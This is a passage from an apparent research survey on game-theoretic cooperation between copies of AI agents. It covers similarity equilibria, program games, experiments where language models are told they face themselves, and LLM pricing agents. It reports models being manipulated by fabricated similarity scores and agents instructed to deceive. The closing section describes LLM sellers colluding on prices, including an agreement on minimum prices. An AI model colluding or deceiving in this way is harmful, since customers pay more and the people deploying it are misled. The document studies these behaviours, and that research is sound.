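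Schwarz would rather change what the agents care about. In his version of the dilemma, both prisoners serve one year if both stay silent and five years if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves ten. If each prisoner cares about the other's years as much as their own, staying silent is never worse than confessing. When the other stays silent, it reduces the total from 10 years to 2, and when the other confesses, the total is 10 either way. A causal decision theorist who cares equally about both prisoners can therefore cooperate without any theory of mirrored choice. But the owner of a negotiating agent will usually want it to care more about them than about the other side.

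### How much similarity is enough

Kundu and colleagues tried to describe the way many language models actually reason, without addressing which theory is right. They define a similarity value *b*, between 0 and 1, as the chance a player assigns to the other player changing strategy if it does. In a similarity equilibrium, all players use the same strategy and none expects to gain by changing, given the chance that the others will change too.

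Let *T*, *R*, *P* and *S* stand for the temptation, reward, punishment and sucker's payoffs. Suppose two players are cooperating and one considers switching to defection. If it stays, it gets *R*. If it switches, the other switches as well with probability *b*, leaving both with *P*, and otherwise keeps cooperating, giving the defector *T*. Cooperation therefore withstands the switch if

*R* ≥ *bP* + (1 − *b*)*T*, which means *b* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

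Now suppose both are defecting. A player who stays gets *P*. A player who switches to cooperation gets *R* if the other follows and *S* if it doesn't, so the switch pays if

*bR* + (1 − *b*)*S* > *P*, which means *b* > (*P* − *S*)/(*R* − *S*).

| Payoffs (*T*, *R*, *P*, *S*) | Cooperation withstands a switch if *b* is at least | Leaving mutual defection pays if *b* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
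| 6, 5, 1, 0 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| $1,001,000, $1,000,000, $1,000, $0 | 1/1,000 | 1/1,000 |
| 5, 3, 1, 0 (Hofstadter's letter, with two players) | 1/2 | 1/3 |

In the first three rows, defecting gains a player the same amount whatever the other player does, and the two thresholds are equal. Only mutual defection is stable below that threshold, and only mutual cooperation is stable above it.

The last row is more complicated because a player can also shift slightly, by defecting with some small probability. When such shifts are allowed, mutual cooperation is stable only if *b* is at least 2/3, and mutual defection only if *b* is at most 1/4. Between those values, the stable strategy is mixed. At *b* = 1/2, for example, each player cooperates two-thirds of the time.

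In the Prisoner's Dilemma, *b* is the probability that the other player cooperates if this one does, minus the probability that it cooperates if this one defects. For the copy that didn't know its own odds, that is 82% minus 18%, or 0.64. For the one that knew them, it is 0. *b* can differ from the rate at which two agents make the same choice. Two copies of GPT-5 Nano usually match, since both nearly always defect, but if they choose independently, *b* is 0 because neither choice is evidence about the other. When *q* is the same after either choice, *b* equals 2*q* − 1, so the evidential threshold of *q* = 3/4 is the same as *b* = 1/2, and Lewis's 0.5005 is the same as *b* = 0.001.

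If *b* is 0, the other player never follows, and a similarity equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which everyone plays the same strategy. If *b* is 1, the other player always follows, so the players must use whichever shared strategy gives them the highest payoff. For values in between, Kundu and colleagues proved that each player in a two-player game gets at least the best payoff available from any shared strategy, minus (1 − *b*) times the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and *b* = 0.9, each player is guaranteed at least 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7. Here the players get 2, because *b* is well above the threshold for cooperation.

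The guarantee weakens quickly as more players join, because it requires every other player to follow. With eleven players and *b* = 0.9, all ten others follow only about 35% of the time. How much this matters depends on the game. If players contribute to a fund that grows by half before they share it equally, a player gains by contributing when *b* is above 1/2 with three players, or above about 0.66 with a hundred.

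In the Stag Hunt from earlier, mutual hare-hunting stops being stable once *b* is above 3/4, so only stag-hunting remains stable. In Chicken with a prize of 2 and a fighting cost of 10, each player's chance of fighting falls from 20% at *b* = 0 to about 7% at *b* = 1/2, and reaches zero only at *b* = 1. Some games, including a version of rock-paper-scissors, have no similarity equilibrium for values of *b* between 0 and 1.

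None of this should persuade a causal decision theorist. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that someone who regards similarity as only a correlation will defect at every value of *b*.

### When owners choose the policies

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, found a way for similar agents to cooperate that a causal decision theorist can accept. In their model, two owners each submit a policy to play on their behalf. Before acting, each policy receives a number indicating how different the two are. An owner who submits a greedier policy therefore changes the number the other policy receives, which may cause that policy to defect.

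In the simplest example, each owner picks a threshold for its policy. The policy sees the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player, and cooperates if this total is no greater than its own threshold. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets nothing. If both thresholds are 1, both policies always cooperate.

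Suppose one owner lowers its threshold to 0.9. The gap is now 0.1, so its policy defects 20% of the time, partly because the threshold is lower and partly because the difference looks larger. The other policy defects 10% of the time. When a player defects, it gains 1 and the other player loses 3, so the first owner gains 0.2 from its own policy's defections and loses 0.3 from the other's. Neither owner gains by changing its threshold alone, so the original thresholds are an ordinary Nash equilibrium between the owners, which doesn't require either of them to treat its choice as evidence about the other's.

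With the right signal, any outcome can be an equilibrium if it gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. Some of these outcomes are lopsided. But for games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, Oesterheld and colleagues proved that under some natural conditions on the signal, the best equilibrium gives both owners the same payoff.

They also tested whether neural networks could learn policies that cooperate only with similar policies. To cooperate or defect, a network had to approximate a complicated function. Full cooperation gave each network a payoff of −1, and full defection gave each −5. The networks took turns training to maximize their own payoffs against each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of −5.26. Cooperating only with similar policies helps only if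 the opponent already does the same, so training didn't push either network to learn it first.

The researchers next pretrained each network to do well against both an exact copy of itself and randomly generated opponents. The pairs cooperated almost fully at the start of the second stage of training, but quickly unlearned some of that cooperation. Of the 28 pairs, 26 settled into partial cooperation, and the average payoff across all pairs was −2.77. The experiment shows that such cooperation can survive some selfish training, but the networks needed pretraining to start cooperating.

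### Programs that read each other

If each player can read the other's source code, the two can condition their behaviour on much more than a single number. In a program game, each player submits a program that receives the other's code as input and then chooses an action. A program equilibrium is a set of programs from which no player gains by substituting a different one alone. Economists and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that the following program can sustain cooperation in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma:

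*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1.

The program is extremely brittle because it compares text rather than behaviour. If one player adds a space or renames a variable, the two programs still act identically against any third program but defect against each other. Programs that two companies wrote independently for the same purpose would almost certainly defect against each other too.

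In 2014 Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues described a sturdier program called FairBot. It searches for a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on what it can prove about the other's. This follows from a theorem in logic by Martin Löb, which states that a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both FairBots cooperate". If it were provable, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates and so would cooperate, which would make the statement true. That conditional follows from the programs' code, so the system can prove it, and by Löb's theorem the system can also prove that both cooperate. Both programs find this proof and cooperate.

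FairBot's choice depends on what the other program does, not on how it is written, so differently written versions of FairBot can cooperate with each other. If its proof system is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. However, it does cooperate with programs that cooperate with everyone, even though a selfish player would do better to defect against them. A stricter version called PrudentBot defects against such programs.

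These results apply to short programs that can be analysed logically. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and nobody can yet use them to prove that the model will cooperate. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that even having two networks read each other's numbers is awkward, since at least one would have to take a network as large as itself as input.

### Language models as programmers

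Language models can, however, write short programs and submit those instead. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) first tested whether models understand such code. The models were given 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model tested, was right 88% of the time when comments were removed and the strategies' names disguised, and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled. The models did worse on strategies that involved chance. Even at the best score, a player who relied on the model's answers would misjudge about one program in eight, which is far from the certainty of a proof.

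In the main experiment, agents running on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 wrote programs to play each other. Each program could read its opponent's current code while running, and after every ten-round game the agents saw the opponent's program and rewrote their own. One type of agent was instructed to maximize its score, another to do so without deception or exploitation, and a third to use deception where it helped. The agents were copies in the sense used here, though their instructions differed and were sometimes opposed.

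The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often but did not clearly outscore them. All three types did best against the cooperative agents, whose own scores fell only moderately when they met the other types. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, programs relied less and less on reading each other's code and came to resemble tit-for-tat. The experiment is therefore better evidence about reciprocity than about program equilibrium, which doesn't require repetition.

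Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the scores to model a population in which successful types become more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could end up either all cooperative or all deceptive. They also tried a game in which players move around a grid collecting coins, and taking a coin of the opponent's color earns a point but takes two from the opponent. In that game, the plain score-maximizers always took over. Whether the programs cooperated therefore depended heavily on the game, even though the same model wrote all the programs.

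### Imperfect copies, rival instructions and fakes

Real agents are rarely exact copies. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this weakens the link between two agents' choices without removing it. If one of two slightly unreliable calculators shows 7,336, the other probably does too. The thresholds above support this argument, at least for readers who accept the reasoning behind them, because cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma never requires *b* to be exactly 1. But agents can't infer *b* from a general measure of resemblance. Two models may give the same answers to 95% of quiz questions and still respond differently to the thought that the other player is similar.

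Opposed instructions are a more serious problem. Hofstadter's argument doesn't directly apply to a buyer's agent and a seller's agent, because they face different decisions. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) extends the argument to games in which the players have different roles. Its method repeatedly discards any outcome that gives a player less than it could guarantee itself among the remaining outcomes. In one example, the Nash equilibrium gives the two players payoffs of 5 and 6, but two rounds of elimination leave only an outcome that gives them 6 and 8. In some games no outcome survives. When one does, it is the only one, and no other outcome is better for both players. The method also requires the players to predict each other correctly, which copies can do only if they know each other's role and goals.

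No such method helps if an owner has told its agent to defect. That agent will defect whatever the other one concludes, so *b* is 0. An owner may well be tempted to do this, because an agent that defects against a copy that cooperates earns 3 instead of 2. The other agent usually can't see its opponent's instructions, but it can allow for the risk. For example, an agent might be sure that an uninstructed copy would mirror it, but think there is a 40% chance that the other has been told to defect. Then *b* is 0.6, and with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 the agent should still cooperate. If it thinks the chance is 60%, it should defect.

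Agents can cheat in the same way with similarity scores. Kundu and colleagues found that some models cooperated because of scores based only on dice rolls, and they warn that fabricated scores could be used to manipulate agents. If a genuine score of 0.9 means *b* = 0.9, cooperating is worthwhile until constant defectors hold more than about 44% of such scores, when the average *b* drops below 1/2. Until then, fakers do better than honest players, so their numbers are likely to grow if nobody checks the scores.

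In Oesterheld and colleagues' model, owners can't profit from faking similarity, because the signal comes from the policies that actually play. A player in a program game likewise has to be sure that the program it has read is the one its opponent will run. A company that hosts both agents could confirm that they run on the same model, but it would also have to check their instructions to vouch for how they will act, and rival customers may not want to reveal those instructions.

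## How language models behave when told they face themselves

An agent can face a copy of itself without knowing it, or believe that it faces a copy when it doesn't. The arguments for mirrored choice give an agent a reason to cooperate only if it believes that the other player decides as it does, so experiments have to separate whether an agent believes it faces a copy from whether it actually does.

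Playing against a copy makes little difference by itself. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language-model agents in four single-round games in which private gain conflicts with joint gain, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played every other agent and itself, and the standard instructions mentioned other players but not copies. The five newer agents nearly always defected, so two copies of any of them would usually get the payoff for joint defection. The sixth, OpenAI's older GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in three of the games and scored worst.

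### A game against "yourself"

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested how a model plays a 20-round public goods game when it is told it is playing itself. In each round, every player receives 10 points and puts any number of them into a shared fund, which grows by a factor of 1.6 before the players split it equally. With two players, a contributed point returns only 0.8 to the player who gave it, so keeping everything earns a player the most points in a single round. But if both contribute everything, each gets 16 points, compared with 10 if both keep everything.

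Long and Teplica told the models in some games that they were playing "another AI agent", and in others that they were playing their own model, which the prompt named. They also told the models to favor the group, told them to maximize their own points, or gave neither instruction. At first, the claim that a model was playing itself was false. GPT-4o always played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick always played Qwen3, with 100 games for each combination of instructions.

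Surprisingly, models told they were playing themselves contributed less when both players were instructed to favor the group, by 0.4 to 2.8 points a round on average, and 2.0 to 3.3 points more when both were instructed to be selfish. One sentence in the paper reverses the direction for the selfish pairs, but it conflicts with the reported averages and the conclusion.

The increase among selfish pairs may come from a mistake in the prompts. The paper's main text includes the instruction to be selfish, but the appendix omits it from the prompt for selfish models told they were playing themselves. If the experiment used the appendix version, these models may have been more generous because they weren't told to be selfish.

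Long and Teplica then repeated the experiment with reworded prompts that did include the instruction. The differences for selfish pairs shrank to between −0.6 and +0.5 points. But they also stopped asking for reasons and stopped reminding the models every round whom they were playing, so the missing instruction may not fully explain the earlier differences. Claude Sonnet 4 had remarked on the reminders, and in one game it counted them up to the seventh. When both players had neutral instructions, naming the model changed average contributions by at most about half a point in either version.

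Long and Teplica used real copies only in their last study, where four instances of one model played together under the same instructions for 50 games in each setting. Every player was a copy of the others whether or not it was told so, so the comparison isolates the effect of telling them. The table shows how contributions changed when the copies were told.

| Model | Told to favor the group | Neutral instructions | Told to maximize own points |
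|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | More, by up to almost 2.5 points | More in the first half of the game | No significant difference |
| Llama 4 Maverick | More, by up to 1.5 points | No significant difference | Less, because it began defecting earlier |
| Qwen3 | More in the first five rounds | No significant difference | More throughout, by up to 2.5 points |
| GPT-4o | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

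The selfish players are the best test of mirrored choice, because a player who wants to help the group has reason to contribute whoever the others are. In a four-player game, a selfish player gets back only 0.4 points for each point it contributes, but 1.6 if all its copies do the same. Only Qwen3 acted as though it expected its copies to match it, and Llama did the reverse.

Even Qwen3's result has another possible explanation. The prompts that named the model said it was playing "with" three others and didn't mention opponents, while the prompts that didn't name it said it was playing "against" three other AIs and called them "opponents". The friendlier wording could have raised contributions without any reasoning about mirroring. But the wording can't be the only influence, because the earlier two-player prompts differed in the same way, and GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 mostly gave less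 when the prompt named them.

### From a name to a number

The other player's name doesn't indicate how likely the two players are to make the same choice. Kundu and colleagues instead told nine models that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to their own, then had them play a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. They also told the models that both agents were trying to maximize their own points and had the same information. The researchers made up the similarity scores, which ran from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They collected only ten answers from each model at each score, so a cooperation rate of 70% could easily be off by 15 points.

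Without a similarity score, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. GPT-4o mixed the two actions whatever the score.

Six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected at a similarity score of 0%, cooperated more as the score rose, and reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated, even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 70% cooperation at a score of 80%, then fell back to 0% at full similarity.

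Kundu and colleagues used another language model to sort the written reasoning into 17 kinds of justification. Maximizing one's own payoff was important at every score, while concern for the players' total payoff was mostly absent. As the score rose, the models more often argued that both players would reach the same decision, in up to 96% of answers. Going by what they wrote, the models cooperated because they thought it would increase their own payoff, not out of loyalty to agents like themselves.

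Many of the models treated the score as a probability. Qwen, given a score of 40%, assumed a 40% chance that the other player would copy its choice and a 60% chance that it would defect regardless. Cooperating was then worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and defecting was worth 1, so Qwen defected. On this assumption, cooperating is the better choice when the score is above 50%.

In one of its cooperative answers, Claude Haiku assumed instead that a player who didn't match it would do the opposite. At 80%, cooperating was then worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 and defecting 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. Cooperating is worth more only above 75%. Since the scores rose in steps of ten, a model using Qwen's assumption would first cooperate at 60%, and one using Haiku's at 80%. The six models reached full cooperation within a range that has these same two endpoints.

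The same model could also reason in opposite ways about the same score. In one answer at a score of 60%, Gemma calculated the expected payoffs and cooperated. In another, it argued that a similar player would also notice that defecting is dominant, and defected, as Haiku did at 100%.

### Calculation or cue

Models don't always report their real reasons, so a more informative test is to change the game and see whether their choices change as the calculation predicts. Kundu and colleagues raised the payoff for joint cooperation from 2 to 5 and the temptation to defect from 3 to 6, which lowers the similarity needed for cooperation from 50% to 20%. Another version, with payoffs of 10 and 11, lowers it to 10%. With these higher payoffs, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma were already cooperating almost all the time at similarity scores between 10% and 30%. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 doesn't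 affect the threshold, and it made little difference to the models' choices.

Gemini's choices also came closer to the calculation when it reasoned more. At its highest reasoning setting, it switched abruptly from defection to cooperation at about 50%. If a model were only reacting to the positive tone of the word "similar", there would be no reason for it to switch at that point, or to switch earlier when cooperation had a higher payoff.

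But some models also responded to changes in wording that left the information unchanged. Kundu and colleagues tried describing the other agent by how different it was, so "70% similar" became "30% different". Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini behaved much as before, and DeepSeek cooperated slightly less. Gemma cooperated only if the other agent was 0% different, and Haiku stopped cooperating altogether. Three models also cooperated at least some of the time when told only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable.

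The researchers then told five models where the score supposedly came from. The sources included seven published tests, on subjects ranging from expert-level mathematics to career interests, and the models' own behaviour in this type of game. In two other versions, the score came from comparing random sequences that someone else had produced by rolling a die or tossing a coin for each agent. Here the researchers told the models that the agents' own answers had been disregarded, and asked the models to think hard about how relevant the source was.

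The source made little difference. Only DeepSeek and Gemma identified the dice and coins as irrelevant, and they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the random sequences matched perfectly. Kundu and colleagues compare this to an experiment in which people were more helpful to strangers who shared their birthday.

Most of these models do seem to reason about mirrored choice, but they assume without checking that the score is the probability that the other player will follow them. A career questionnaire provides very little evidence about that probability, and a coin provides none. DeepSeek comes closest to both doing the calculation and questioning the score. Gemini calculates more consistently but will accept almost any score. Haiku's choices depend so much on the prompt that it is hard to attribute a settled way of reasoning to it, and GPT-5.4 mini chooses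 the dominant strategy in this game.

Kundu and colleagues also calculated real similarity scores for pairs drawn from five models, then had the pairs play using those scores. An average payoff of 1 would mean that both models always defected, and 2 would mean that both always cooperated. When the score was the share of matching answers on a personality test or a set of moral dilemmas, the average payoff was about 1.7. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a very hard academic test, the models' answers differed so much that nearly all the models defected, and the average payoff was 1.02.

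The researchers then let each model read another's exam answers and explanations and judge for itself how similar the two models were. The models gave high scores, and the average payoff rose to 1.62, even though the models themselves had not changed. They generally gave lower scores when they saw only the answers, so a familiar style of explanation may make two models seem more alike than they are.

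Wording and presentation also affect cooperation when the prompt doesn't mention similarity. *More at Stake* (2026) tested five models on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and found that their cooperation depended on the language of the prompt and the size of the payoffs. When no payoff was above 1, all five cooperated more with a selfish persona than with a cooperative one. Claude and Gemini showed the opposite pattern at larger payoffs. These results are a reason for caution about Kundu and colleagues' finding that scaling the payoffs made little difference, since that finding comes from single-round games and only two larger payoff scales.

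### More players and other games

Similarity scores were much less effective at producing cooperation in a three-player public goods game. Gemini still cooperated at high rates when the score was 60% or higher, but DeepSeek and Gemma never cooperated more than 42% of the time. Gemma cooperated only when the score was 100%, and Haiku never cooperated.

DeepSeek and Gemma did not apply their two-player reasoning to the three-player game. If the similarity score is the chance that each other player will follow, the threshold for contributing is 50%, the same as in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, because each contributed unit returns half a unit to every player whatever the others do. Kundu and colleagues suggest that similarity is less reassuring with more players, because if each of the other two follows with probability 1/2, both follow only a quarter of the time, but the threshold in this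 game doesn't depend on how often both follow at once.

The Traveler's Dilemma gives players more than two choices. Two sellers each pick a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus $2, and the other earns the lower price minus $2. Each seller has a reason to undercut the other by a dollar, and if both keep following this logic, they end up at $2. Gemma chose the cooperative price only at 100% similarity, and then only about 60% of the time. DeepSeek responded to most similarity scores as it had in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it mostly defected at 100%, where cooperation should be easiest.

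In the Stag Hunt, the models usually hunted stag even when given no score, so a high score could not make them do so much more often. A low score had more effect because it made them choose hare, the safer option.

The models' responses were more worrying in Chicken. In this version, a driver who goes straight gains 1 if the other swerves, a driver who swerves alone loses 1, and each driver loses 10 in a crash. Without a similarity score, most models swerved 90% of the time, as in the mixed equilibrium, and at most scores, most of them swerved every time. At a score of 0%, however, Gemini swerved only 70% of the time and Gemma never did. The reasoning was that a completely different player wouldn't choose the same action, so it was safe to go straight. But both players receive the same score, so two copies of Gemma wrongly told they had nothing in common would crash every time.

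### Shared reasoning without shared identity

A model that recognizes itself might cooperate because it favors its own kind or because it expects the other player to make the same choice. Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026), in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, distinguished between these explanations in a study of seven models and more than 200,000 decisions. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy. The apparent effect of self-recognition therefore came from the expected correlation, with no additional effect from identity.

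This fits the reasons that models gave Kundu and colleagues, and it may help explain why naming the model had such mixed effects in Long and Teplica's games. Even with a name, each model still has to guess how closely the other's choice will match its own. In the first version of the games, which asked for reasons, the models seldom discussed playing themselves, though a few noted that both players were AIs with similar reasoning abilities.

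Za and colleagues also found that the same instruction to be "rational" had opposite effects on different model families. Philosophers disagree about what rationality requires against a twin, which makes this result less surprising. Still, once the researchers had observed a model in five to ten scenarios, their forecasts explained about half of the variation in its behaviour in new ones.

In practice, agents will often have to judge how similar they are from each other's past behavior. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents running on large general-purpose models consistently settled into stable cooperation when they planned ahead in simple social dilemmas. According to Kundu and colleagues, these agents could see either a full history of their games with each other or how each had played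 against the same scripted characters. An agent that has only seen its partner play scripted characters has no past favors to return, so if it cooperates, similarity becomes a more plausible explanation than reciprocity.

Meulemans and colleagues explain the cooperation with a theoretical "embedded" agent, which predicts its own future actions along with everything else in the world. The agent is uncertain about how it makes decisions, so when it decides to cooperate, it learns something about any partner that resembles it. Like the copy that had read its own test results, an agent that already knew its odds of cooperating would learn nothing about its partner by choosing. For embedded agents, Meulemans and colleagues replace the Nash equilibrium with an "embedded equilibrium".

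### What models think about decision theory

Researchers have also asked models directly about the decision theories behind mirrored choice. In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb's problem and similar cases. Some test whether a model can work out what a theory recommends, and others ask which answer the model favors. Kundu and colleagues report that more capable models in that study tended to favor evidential decision theory, and that Anthropic found the same trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7. If the trend continues, copies of future models may be more willing than copies of GPT-5.4 mini to treat each other's choices as linked.

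Training can push a model the other way. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* describes an experiment that applied reinforcement learning (RL), or training by reward, to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. The model read 32 versions of a Prisoner's Dilemma played against another instance with the same weights and prompt. In one version, two market vendors decide whether to hold their price or slash it. Each gets 1 if both hold and 0 if both slash. If only one slashes, that vendor gets 2 and the other loses 1.

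For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers and graded each by how much it would earn on average against the others. If a fraction *p* of the other answers hold, an answer that holds earns *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, while one that slashes earns 2*p*. Slashing always earns one point more. Because the grading treats copies as separate competitors, training makes the model slash more often against copies of itself, even though it would earn more if all its answers held.

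Training also changed Kimi's stated opinions, making it 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is correct. On 130 attitude questions from Oesterheld and colleagues' set, 24 answers changed from evidential to causal, and two changed the other way. The researchers think developers are unlikely to train commercial models on games exactly like these, and that more varied training might put much less pressure on models to reason causally. When they asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which theory they preferred, each model chose functional decision theory all 100 times.

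These opinions also depend on how the question is worded. After training, Kimi agreed in 18 of 20 answers that cooperating in a twin's dilemma is irrational, which it had never done before training. But it still answered no all 20 times when asked whether LessWrong, an online forum whose users mostly favour cooperating with a twin, recommends irrational behaviour in that dilemma. Mentioning the forum seems to have made the model return to the arguments popular there.

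It can be hard to tell whether a model is reasoning or responding to cues, as one of Kimi's answers from the first step of training shows. Kimi first concluded that it should slash its price because slashing was the dominant strategy. It then noted that an identical model had been given the same sheet, decided that it was in effect choosing for both, and held its price. It also wrote that puzzles about identical copies are often designed to elicit cooperation. The mirroring argument may have persuaded it, or it may have recognized a familiar puzzle and given the expected answer.

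Kimi also reasoned that the two outputs would match because the model was deterministic or nearly so, but they often differed. If all 16 answers to a prompt had agreed, they would have received the same grade, and the training would have had nothing to reinforce.

### Cooperation that doesn't depend on mirroring

Agents can also cooperate under arrangements that give a causal decision theorist a reason to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues compared four of these. In repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round. In reputation, players change partners every round but can see how a new partner has behaved. In mediation, players can hand their decision to a third party whose plan they know in advance. In contracting, players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does. The agents proposed the mediation plans and contracts themselves and voted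 on them.

Mediation resembles the program that cooperates only with an identical program. The mediator can cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate to it, and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, delegating to this mediator is never worse than defecting, and it is better if the other player also delegates. A player can therefore choose to delegate without judging whether the other player resembles it.

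The table gives the average payoff as a share of the possible gain, where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result for a simulated population in which more successful models become more common.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' own records | 32% | Not measured |
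| Reputation, with records of partners' past partners too | 23% | Not measured |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracting | 80% | 100% |

Reputation was the least effective way to get the models to cooperate, and giving them more information made it even less effective. They cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record.

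By comparison, Kundu and colleagues' similarity scores produced about 72% of the possible gain when based on the personality or moral tests, but only about 2% when based on matching answers on the academic exam. The comparison probably favors the similarity scores, because those results come only from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the models did best, while the figures in the table average four games.

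When models competed without an arrangement to support cooperation, the more cooperative ones died out. With repetition, mediation or contracting, the models that cooperated successfully spread, and populations moved close to full cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues proved that cooperation can be an equilibrium under each arrangement if the agents expect enough future rounds and, for reputation, see enough of each other's history. Everyone defecting remains an equilibrium too, so cooperation was not guaranteed.

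## Copies competing for profit and scarce resources

Cooperation benefits the agents that achieve it, but it may harm other people. When the agents are sellers, their customers pay higher prices. Copies can also fail to cooperate. If they want something that only a few of them can have, such as a place in a queue, they may all try to take it at once, and hardly any of them will get it.

### Why a single round drives prices down

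The usual model of price competition is the Bertrand game, in which sellers set their prices at the same time and customers then choose. Suppose two shops sell the same lamp, which costs each shop $10, and every customer buys from the cheaper shop. If both charge $15, they split the customers and make $5 on each lamp. A shop that cuts its price to $14.99 makes a cent less per lamp but sells twice as many. The other shop then gains by charging $14.98, and so on until the price is within a cent or two of cost. At that point, a shop that raises its price alone sells nothing, and one that charges less than cost loses money on every sale.

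If the products differ slightly, some customers stay with the more expensive seller, so the equilibrium price is somewhat above cost. Most of the pricing experiments below use a market like this, where each unit costs the seller 1. With two sellers, the equilibrium price is 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both firms would charge about 1.92. Two sellers charging 1.92 are much like two cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each would earn more this round by undercutting the other. But if they compete repeatedly, each can punish the other's price cuts in later rounds.

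### How programs learn to punish a price cut

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues had pairs of simple learning programs set prices in this market. The programs used Q-learning. Each kept a table of estimates of the current and future profit from charging each of 15 prices, given which of the 225 possible pairs of prices had been charged in the previous round. A program usually charged the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried another at random. After every round, it updated its estimate for the price it had just charged.

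With typical settings, the pairs ended up with about 85% of the extra profit that a monopolist would make over the competitive level. To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other program then dropped its price to about 1.54, whether the first cut was large or small. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. The first cut was unprofitable more than 95% of the time and reduced the long-run profit of the program that made it by 3% to 4% on average. Programs that gave no weight to future profit, or had no memory of the previous round, learned to charge close to the competitive price.

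The two programs had the same design and settings, but each filled in its own table, so they were not copies in the sense used here. They didn't always act alike either. Both settled on the same fixed price in only 28% of sessions. In the rest, they charged different prices, cycled through several, or both.

In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel object that such programs learn to collude too slowly to matter to a firm. The rivals also have to commit to the same algorithm, with the same settings and list of prices, from the same moment, even though another pricing rule outperforms that algorithm. They argue that firms could hardly synchronize this closely without an explicit cartel agreement.

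This objection is much weaker for language models, which are already trained when firms buy them. Two firms can end up with the same model because both bought a popular product.

### Language models as sellers

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two GPT-4 agents in this market for 300 rounds. They instructed each agent, in everyday language, to maximize long-run profit. Each agent saw recent prices and its own sales, and wrote notes for its next turn. Nobody told the agents that their rival was a program, and they could communicate only through their prices.

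The agents consistently charged more than the competitive price, but how much more depended on a few words in their instructions. When the instructions repeated the importance of profit, the agents' combined profits came close to a monopolist's. When the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, the average price was 1.69. When an agent with the first set of instructions competed against one with the second, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the agent told that lower prices usually sell more charged less than its rival and earned more. In 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with two copies of GPT-5.2, using the first set of instructions, and the average price was 1.79.

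The agents' plans occasionally mentioned price wars, nearly always as something to avoid. To test whether such plans affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the sessions to an early round, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence warning against price wars, and ran that round again. The agent charged substantially more. It also tended to cut its price after its rival did, and these cuts faded over several rounds, much as they did with Calvano and colleagues' programs.

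Agents can also collude by doing different things. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), two firms could each produce two goods, and the agents running them divided the market. Each firm withdrew from the good that its rival could make more cheaply, so the difference in costs gave the agents a way to decide who would make which good.

Anthropic ran a Bertrand game with three to eight agents that all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost at once. One wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. After Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

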